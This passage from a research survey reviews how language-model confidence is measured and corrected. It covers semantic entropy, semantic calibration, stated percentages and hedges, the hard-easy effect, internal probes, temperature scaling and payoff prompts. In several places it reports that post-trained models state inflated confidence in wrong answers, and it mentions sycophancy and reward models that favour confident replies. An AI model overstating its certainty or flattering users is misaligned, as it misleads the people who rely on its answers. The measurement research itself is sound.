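Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this in three steps.

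1. **Sample.** The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. **Group.** Another language model judges whether one answer implies the other, given the question, and whether the reverse holds. If both do, the answers go into the same group.
3. **Compute the entropy.** Each group C gets a probability, and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C)

P(C) is the summed probability of the answers in group C, divided by the sum for all the sampled answers. The probabilities are adjusted for length, though Farquhar and colleagues admit there is little theoretical justification for this. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each group instead. It performs about as well and works on models whose probabilities aren't available, as GPT-4's weren't at the time.

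If four of ten answers are "Florence", four are "He was born in Florence" and two are "Rome", the first two wordings share a meaning and the discrete semantic entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. Treating the three wordings as separate answers would give 1.05, about twice as high. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten have different meanings.

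Farquhar and colleagues tested six post-trained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions and one set of arithmetic questions. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions and asked for one brief sentence, without giving solved examples, so the answers were closed-book and zero-shot. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True), even though P(True) used up to 20 solved examples.

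Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so someone has to check a batch of answers to find out what accuracy a value of 0.50 corresponds to.

The method is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The method can raise false alarms when it groups answers too strictly. Llama 2 Chat 70B dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some answers and to October 1, 1998 in others, and the method counted this as disagreement.

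The main drawback is the extra computation. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much as generating one, and grouping them takes between 18 judgments, if they all agree, and 90, if none do. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a substitute from 2024, semantic entropy probes, designed to keep most of the quality without repeated sampling. Ten answers are also a small sample. If the model's true probability for an answer is 80%, the share observed in ten answers will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 50 answers.

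### Why agreement can match accuracy

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that appeared at ICLR in 2026, measures a model's confidence by drawing 50 answers to a question at temperature 1 and grouping them by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the semantic confidence, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right. Because this share is a probability, it can be checked for calibration. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy.

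Pretraining does not directly reward a match between the share of a model's answers that have the same meaning and how often that meaning is right, since the training loss concerns the next token. The argument for why the match arises anyway is that a mismatch would leave the loss higher than necessary. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers share one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the total probability of all phrasings of that answer to 60% would reduce the average loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. Because this adjustment is simple, training should already have made it.

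Nakkiran and colleagues divide the argument into three claims, which have different standing:

- A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They prove this.
- Pretraining leaves no adjustment undone that would have been easy to learn. This is an assumption, with partial support from earlier theory.
- The adjustment is easy if the model can tell, from the question alone and at each later token, how likely its answer is to end up in the favored group. They prove that a small addition to such a model could carry it out, but not that training would find it.

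The last condition matters most, because the model has to lower the probability of "Paris", "It's" and "The capital" by the right amounts before it writes anything. To do this, it has to predict what it is about to write, but it doesn't need the correct answer.

The theory thus predicts good calibration for base models that answer at once, and Nakkiran and colleagues tested it in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were, which means that a small model can be wrong most of the time and still disagree with itself to the right degree. (Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improves with size, but on lettered options, where a small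 model may struggle with the format.)

Post-trained models were often overconfident. In the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame instruction tuning in general, but one of their comparisons suggests the problem comes from training on people's preferences between replies. They tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained on example responses, and that second model after further training on preferences. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. Training on example responses uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the argument still applies to it, but preference training uses a different objective.

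Step-by-step reasoning broke calibration in mathematics, as predicted, because a model can't anticipate its answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest majority. On the two factual sets, no group of models was underconfident, with or without reasoning.

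All of these prompts contained five solved examples. The table shows how few of the results discussed so far come from the bare setting:

| Result | Solved examples in the prompt | Closed-book | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues: poor calibration | None, but some models had trained on such questions | Partly | Option or words from a passage |
| Kadavath and colleagues: good calibration on options | 0 and 5 | Mostly | Letter |
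| Kadavath and colleagues: good calibration of P(True) | 20 | Yes, for trivia | Free text |
| OpenAI: damage from post-training | Not stated with the chart | Yes | Letter |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues: the same damage | 0 | Yes | Letter |
| Farquhar and colleagues: semantic entropy | 0 | Yes | Sentence |
| Nakkiran and colleagues: calibration over meanings | 5 | Yes | Free text |

Only Farquhar and colleagues tested free-text answers without examples or documents, and they measured discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) rather than calibration. Examples probably make the other free-text results look better, because they settle the form of the answer and so give the model one less reason to spread its probability across different phrasings.

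### Questions with several right answers

Agreement between repeated answers is a useful signal of confidence only when a question has one correct answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare two questions about headache drugs. A model asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol says acetaminophen in 18 of 20 attempts, which gives that answer a confidence of 0.9. When asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it says acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times. Both drugs are correct answers, so the model is again right in 18 of 20 attempts, but the confidence for acetaminophen falls to 0.3.

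Their benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. A typical one asks for a person who received a certain award between two given years, and widening the range adds right answers without changing the kind of fact. These are results for Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained:

| | One right answer | Six right answers | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, all questions mixed |
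|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% | | |
| Confidence from agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8% | 45.2% | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 77.6% | 71.0% | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% | 0.729 | 0.667 |

Agreement among repeated answers is only three points above accuracy when a question has one right answer, but 26 points below when it has six. P(True) hardly changes, because the model judges one answer at a time and the other right answers don't lower its score. P(True) was far too high for questions with one right answer, though, so it ends up closer to accuracy with six without the model judging its answers any better.

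Wang and colleagues say that existing methods collapse on mixed questions. "Collapse" describes the change in confidence levels better than the change in AUROCs, which fall by five to seven points, with agreement still ahead of P(True). Confidence drops more in larger models (15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 6 for the 8-billion one), presumably because they can name more of the right answers. Wang and colleagues' own method adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using only the top one, and raises the AUROC on mixed questions slightly, to 0.767.

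### Long answers and other languages

Token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence in long answers. In their second experiment, Müller and colleagues had post-trained and reasoning models write out full solutions to science and mathematics questions. The solutions averaged 286 tokens on the easiest set and 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. One of the four methods they applied to these texts multiplied together a confidence for every token, which gave almost every answer a score near zero. Even if every token had a confidence of 0.999, a 2,403-token answer would score about 9%.

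Only agreement on the final answer, over ten attempts, tracked accuracy well across models and subjects. Müller and colleagues measured something different from the study that found post-training and reasoning break semantic calibration, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. For the multiple-choice questions, they had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong, so consistently rejecting a wrong option also counts as a success. They summarized the results by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which stays high even if a model is overconfident by the same amount in every bin. Their result is good evidence that agreement remains informative in long answers, but weaker evidence that 80% agreement means 80% accuracy.

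There is less evidence for languages other than English, and it is older. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, tested models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters and found them poorly calibrated outside English. Solved examples in the prompt improved Llama 2's calibration on multilingual data. The tests included extractive models, which pick the answer out of a supplied passage, so the results aren't all closed-book (*On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, 2023 preprint). It remains to be tested whether a current model's answers agree with one another as reliably in Swahili as in English.

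### The same wrong answer every time

All three signals miss an error that the model makes with high probability. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, ten attempts produced ten identical answers. Their semantic entropy is zero, the same as when the model gives the correct answer every time. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since an answer with a probability of 80% has an 11% chance of appearing in all ten attempts.

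In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on facts the model could produce, rather than facts it had learned wrongly. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly in all of six attempts, then asked them again with two different prompts. In one, a childlike speaker first asks for help with a big school project. In the other, a student named Bob answers questions for a test that he only needs to pass. Both prompts included one solved example and no documents.

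The new setting made the models get some of these questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but 10–40% of the wrong answers still fell on the certain side. Post-training raised the probabilities of wrong answers. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability above 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability above 0.9.

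Random noise would also produce a few confident errors, but they should rarely be the same ones in both settings. For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, the confident errors in the two settings overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random selections of errors.

The percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because Simhi and colleagues chose prompts they knew would cause mistakes, and the one about Bob contains deliberate misspellings. They also left out errors on facts that a model has learned wrongly, such as Gemma 2's answer, in Arabic, that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai. Repeating the question can't expose such an error, and asking the model whether its answer is true can't either if that judgment draws on the same false association.

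## Confidence that models state in words and numbers

A user can ask a chatbot how sure it is of an answer. This works on any model, including commercial ones that don't expose their token probabilities, and adds only a few tokens to the answer.

### How researchers ask for confidence

Researchers ask in several formats:

- **A percentage.** The prompt for SimpleQA asks the model for its best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%.
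- **A probability for every option.** On a multiple-choice question, the model divides 100% among the options.
- **A phrase from a list.** The model picks an expression such as "almost certain" or "likely", and the researchers convert it to a number.

How phrases are converted to numbers affects the measured calibration. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, took their numbers from a survey that asked 123 people what such phrases meant to them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven phrases evenly, from 0% for "very low" to 100% for "very high". On that scale, a model that is right 90% of the time when it says "very high" is overconfident by ten points, even though few people would object to calling 90% "very high".

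Calibration also depends on when the model is asked for its probability. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA was 0.07 when it gave its answer and probability in one reply, and 0.13 when they asked for the probability in a follow-up message.

A model generates its stated confidence as text, whether in words or numbers. The decoding rule picks "95" the same way it picks a month for a singer's birthday, and no step looks up the probability the model gave its answer. The numbers often resemble the ones people use in conversation. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models without built-in reasoning stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies to one set of questions. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they examined were multiples of 5%.

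Stated confidence doesn't follow the rules of probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six open models about each of the four options of an MMLU question separately. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, their sum averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

Stated confidence can still be useful, even though it doesn't directly measure anything inside the model. If training has made a model more likely to output "95" after right answers than after wrong ones, then a "95" is evidence that the answer is right.

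### An early disagreement

Two papers from 2023 seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Tian and colleagues found that the confidence post-trained models stated was often better calibrated than their answer probabilities, in many cases with about half the ECE. Xiong, Hu and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found strong overconfidence. Most stated values lay between 80% and 100%, and they barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

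The questions differed. Tian and colleagues used short factual questions that were closed-book, zero-shot and open-ended. They came from TriviaQA, from SciQ (science exams) and from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Xiong and colleagues supplied no documents either, but they mainly tested reasoning, with arithmetic problems, object counting and exam questions on law and ethics. Both groups tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so one can put their results side by side:

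| Questions | Study | Form of the answer | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Tian | Free text | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| SciQ | Tian | Free text | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA | Tian | Free text | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | Xiong | Yes or no | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Professional law | Xiong | Option | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Xiong | Number | 0.66 | 0.31 |
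| Average of Xiong's eight sets | Xiong | Mostly fixed | 0.38 | 0.18 |

(Tian and colleagues' definition leaves it unclear whether they squared the gaps, so small differences between the two studies mean little.)

The measurements hardly conflict. GPT-4's calibration error on TruthfulQA was larger than on any of the eight datasets Xiong and colleagues used, and errors were very low only on TriviaQA. The conclusions differ because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with another signal from the same model, while Xiong and colleagues compared it with perfect calibration. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an error of 0.39, compared with a very poor 0.45 for the other signal.

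Because many commercial models didn't reveal token probabilities, Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, measured as the share that gave the most common answer. Asking models to state a number brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but did less to improve how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better, was 0.937 with stated confidence and 0.950 with agreement. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 0.793 and 0.865.

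Xiong and colleagues' plain prompt asked for an answer and a confidence without any working, which makes mathematics problems harder. When they told GPT-3.5 to reason first, its expected calibration error (ECE) on GSM8K fell from 0.66 to 0.10, because its accuracy rose while its stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 with reasoning answered 93.6% of these problems correctly and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was only 0.064, but a reader couldn't use the stated confidence to tell which answers were wrong.

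Newer comparisons give mixed results on whether a model's stated confidence is more reliable than confidence calculated from its probabilities. In Xia and colleagues' 2026 closed-book, open-ended tests on PopQA, stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probabilities and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' six post-trained models, stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61, against 0.29 for P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when judging an answer. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better than token probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models. But those models had written out their reasoning first, and once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token "C" is nearly certain whether or not C is correct.

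### Overconfidence on difficult factual questions

SimpleQA includes a closed-book, zero-shot, open-ended test of stated confidence, which Wei and colleagues ran on four OpenAI models from 2024. The models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their accuracy was well below the confidence they stated. The larger models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, were better calibrated than their "mini" versions.

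They also asked each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, that share roughly equaled the accuracy. So the model's answer frequency was fairly well calibrated, but the confidence it stated on the same questions was too high.

*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) repeated the stated-confidence test in Chinese and found the same pattern. Calibration improved with size across four Qwen2.5 models, but every model tested was overconfident when it stated more than 50%. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) also found, on questions about software development, that answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct but that the numbers were too high. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which used SimpleQA's prompt, found stated confidence less useful. Models from several families stated high confidence in wrong answers and near-zero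 confidence only when they also said that they didn't know, so the number added little to the words.

The largest published errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects. It is closed-book unless a tester adds tools, and it mixes multiple-choice with short open-ended answers. (Some questions come with an image.) Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported calibration errors above 70% for every model at the launch. Scale Labs, which keeps a leaderboard, calculates the error from the confidence that models state, as a root mean square:

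RMS calibration error = √( Σ [n(m) ÷ N] × (acc(m) − conf(m))² )

The RMS error resembles ECE, but squaring gives large gaps more weight. An encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the leaderboard's values for May 1, 2026. I added the last column, which is the sum of accuracy and RMS error and gives an upper limit on average confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
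|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5% | 77% | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80% | 84% |

The ceilings are no lower for the accurate models than for the weak ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy on the exam was 40 percentage points higher than Nova Pro's, and its calibration error was 42 points lower. A model that stated about 84% confidence for every answer would show almost the same drop in calibration error just by getting more answers right, so these figures are poor evidence that newer models are better at judging whether their answers are correct.

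Both tests also exaggerate overconfidence because of how their questions were chosen. SimpleQA's writers kept a question only if at least one of four model answers to it was wrong, and the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that models could answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. On a test made up of only those 100, the model would be 90% confident and get every question wrong. Later models weren't used to select the questions, but they probably make many of the same errors. Mistakes in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because some confident right answers are marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam and retested eight models on the revised version.

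### The hard-easy effect

People are typically overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. To test whether language models show it too, Michael and colleagues ran 11 models on six sets of questions. They registered their analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick convenient results. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

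That average hides differences in both directions. These are means over the 11 models, calculated from the results for each model:

| Question set | Text supplied | Form of the answer | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading | Passage | Four options | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| SciQ | None | Four options | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| LifeEval | None | Age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
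| BoolQ | None | True or false | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Passage and a finished answer | Confidence only | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LSAT logic | Premises | Five options | 59% | 84% | +25 |

SciQ and BoolQ are the closed-book tests of general knowledge, though neither is open-ended here. Accuracy was 14 points lower on BoolQ than on SciQ, but stated confidence was slightly higher. The format may explain part of this mismatch. On SciQ the models had to divide 100% among four options, which encourages leaving a few percent for each wrong option, while on BoolQ they gave a single number.

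LifeEval avoids such problems by changing only the difficulty. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the real probability from US life tables. For a guess of k years and a margin of r, it is

p = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

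where S(i) is the chance that the person lives to age i and q(i) is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies at that age. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they stated 80.5%, and it was 92.0%.

The slope of this effect is the number of points by which overconfidence rises for each point of difficulty. A model that stated the same confidence every time would have a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its stated confidence barely changed with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, and was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1.

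Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. An automated judge found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from the Claude models. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues excluded responses with such signs.

One simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does. If so, a finding that a model is "overconfident by nine points" depends on the questions as well as the model, and the same model could appear underconfident on a different set.

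### Similar accuracy, different confidence

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave their 15 models four equal groups of closed-book, multiple-choice questions: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly have learned, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

They stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate, tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on Brier score and had a slightly higher ECE (0.086 against 0.069), but that difference could be due to chance. The gap between accuracy and calibration is clearer among less accurate models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, but their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213, respectively. A model could score 0.1875 by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence, and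 five of the 15 models did worse.

Larger models within a generation scored better, and GPT-5 scored worse at its low reasoning setting (0.141) than at its standard (0.117) or high (0.121) setting. Release date predicted scores less reliably. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, scored worst, and its stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%.

On the kiosk type of question, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, presumably because the options contained clues. The prompt may have suggested the number, since it explains that 25 means a random guess among four options. A human volunteer was right on 28% of these questions and had an overall Brier score of 0.105, close to those of the best models, but this isn't a closed-book comparison because the volunteer had internet access and one minute per question.

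### The same answer from the assistant or the user

Stated confidence, like P(True), depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked how confident the model was that it was correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer seemed to be the assistant's:

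| Closed-book test | Form of the answer | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | Option | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, six open models | Free text | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| TruthfulQA, six open models | Free text | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GSM8K, six open models | Number | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | Option | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The size of the effect varies widely between models. For stated percentages on multiple-choice MMLU, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B.

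Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever a user says, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats its own answer as evidence, because it would not have given the answer unless it was confident. But on the multiple-choice questions, the researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's reply in turn, so the model was often expressing confidence in an answer it would never have chosen. A simpler explanation is that assistants in the training text mostly stand by what they have just said, and the model continues that pattern. The snowballing experiments of 2023 also fit this explanation, since GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when shown them in a new conversation.

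The effect may also have inflated the 69% average confidence that Michael and colleagues found on HaluEval. Their prompt gives the model a ready-made answer, describes it as the model's own, and asks for the probability that it is correct. Half of those answers were deliberately false.

### Where the stated number comes from

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three open families. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal vector, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

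The two probes read different directions in the vector space. One can compare directions by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to use it when it states a number.

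A right angle between two probe directions is only weak evidence that the signals are separate. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and perpendicular probes can still give correlated readings. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76–80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees they measured for random sets.

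They also showed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. They asked the same questions with instructions that encouraged high or low confidence, averaged the difference between the resulting vectors, and added some of that difference during generation. Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on the same TriviaQA questions was 48% without this change, 88% when they pushed confidence upward and 18% when they pushed it downward. Vectors from the base model had a similar effect on the post-trained model, so post-training evidently left this mechanism in place.

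In these experiments the model rated its chance of answering a question correctly without answering it. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together, the directions for confidence and accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B were opposed, with a cosine of −0.63. The cosine was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked for a rating alone. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". The name seems premature, because they took the vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result also seems to conflict with LifeEval, where the stated confidence of reasoning models was much better than that of other models, although the reasoning models were mostly larger and had training in reasoning.

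Miao and Ungar cite two other studies from 2026 that relate a model's stated confidence to its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model stores a confidence signal at the tokens next to its answer and retrieves it to state a number, and that this signal contains more information than the token probabilities do. Seo and colleagues traced overconfidence to stated numbers that depend too little on the particular answer. Consistent with this, Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence barely changed when the answer changed to one with a different meaning.

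### Hedges

Few users ask a model for a percentage; they judge its confidence from its wording. An answer that begins "I'm not sure, but I think" sounds less certain than a name alone. Researchers who test numerical confidence tend to ignore such wording. Michael and colleagues, for example, dropped 54 responses that hedged with phrases like "maybe" because they had no rule for scoring them.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to score hedges. They compare how decisively a model makes an assertion with its intrinsic confidence in it, which shows in whether the model contradicts itself when it answers again. For a single assertion, the comparison comes down to

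gap = |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

If a model names Florence as a composer's birthplace half the time and Rome the other half, the answer "He was born in Rome" has a decisiveness near 1 but an intrinsic confidence of 0.5, a gap of about 0.5. "It was either Rome or Florence, and I can't tell which" would have a gap near zero. If the model named Rome every time, "He was born in Rome" would be faithful, and the uncertain answer would count as excessive hedging.

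Yona and colleagues tested a range of post-trained models on several sets of knowledge questions and found them poor at matching their wording to their uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) extends this work with a rank correlation between how decisive a model's wording is and how high its intrinsic confidence is. It separately measures whether intrinsic confidence matches accuracy, which matters because a model that has stored a false fact can state it firmly and still be faithful.

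Tian and colleagues' results give a rough measure of how far off a reader would be in taking a model's words at face value. When the researchers gave GPT-4's phrases the meanings from the survey, the ECE was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.24 on TruthfulQA. When they instead gave each phrase the accuracy it had turned out to have on other questions from the same dataset, the ECE fell to 0.03 on SciQ and 0.08 on TruthfulQA. The phrases contained information about accuracy, but a reader who understood "likely" in the ordinary way would have misjudged how accurate the answers were.

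Readers' preferences may partly explain why models sound confident. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people like assured answers, training on their preferences will teach models to sound assured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that reward models, which stand in for human judges during this training, often favor confident replies whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to show it with low stated confidence, because some users ignore the warning.

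## Methods that bring confidence closer to accuracy

Even when a model's confidence is too high, it often carries some information about which answers are right. Developers can bring confidence closer to accuracy by adjusting the confidence scores afterwards, changing the prompt, or training the model further. All three methods keep the task closed-book.

### Rescaling confidence after training

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, the repair that Kadavath and colleagues tried with a temperature of 2.5. Guo and colleagues derived it from an older method called Platt scaling. It applies the softmax formula from decoding to the scores of the candidate answers, but only to recompute the confidence, so the answer stays as it was. A temperature T above 1 lowers high confidence. The developer needs questions with known answers that the model wasn't trained on, and picks the T that makes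 confidence fit accuracy best on them. For a single confidence c that an answer is right, the formula becomes

q = c^(1/T) ÷ [c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T)]

Model A, an invented model used earlier to compare calibration measures, was right on 75% of its answers at 0.9 confidence and 50% of those at 0.5. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes 0.9 to 0.75 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the model's ECE falls from 0.09 to zero.

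Rescaling confidence with T leaves AUROC at 0.63. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which fitted T on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, attributes this to the unchanged ranking of answers. For any T, a higher original confidence c gives a higher rescaled confidence q, so a wrong answer with high confidence stays near the top.

Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of questions by confidence only when it rescales a single confidence or when each question has two candidate answers. Suppose one question has a top answer at 60% and three others at about 13% each, and another question has a top answer at 58%, a second at 40% and two at 1% each. At T = 2 the top answers fall to 41% and 48%, so the second question now ranks higher. In practice the effect seems small, since rescaling left the AUROC at 0.84 in Xia and colleagues' PopQA tests.

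Temperature can also improve the ranking if it changes which answers the model samples. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature for the tokens and then measured confidence over groups of answers with the same meaning. Both calibration and discrimination improved. This version requires repeated sampling, whereas ordinary temperature scaling needs almost no extra computation.

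The method works only as long as the questions resemble the ones used to fit T, an assumption that Guo and colleagues state openly. If model A moved to harder questions, where its answers at 0.9 were right 40% of the time, the old temperature would still turn 0.9 into 0.75. Refitting wouldn't fully help either, because in the formula for a single confidence no temperature can bring 0.9 below 0.5. (Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant to the score.)

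Calibration methods can fall short on unfamiliar data. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a version of Mistral 7B trained on people's preferences was clearly overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and temperature scaling corrected only part of the error. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a different method. One variant, based on token probabilities, had a low calibration error on familiar data but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities after a switch between two sets of mathematics problems.

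### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

Rescaling requires a confidence signal and a set of graded questions. A prompt requires neither. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tell the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The prompt also asks for a confidence and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if

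p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7

where p is the probability that the answer is right.

A low error rate can simply mean that a model abstains a lot, so Zong and colleagues tested each model in two stages. It first answered or abstained, and after an abstention it had to give its best guess. The guesses show how many right answers the model had withheld. These are the results on PopQA:

| Model | Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Right answers kept |
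|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | Cutoff on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission to say "I don't know" | 70% | 33% | 84% |
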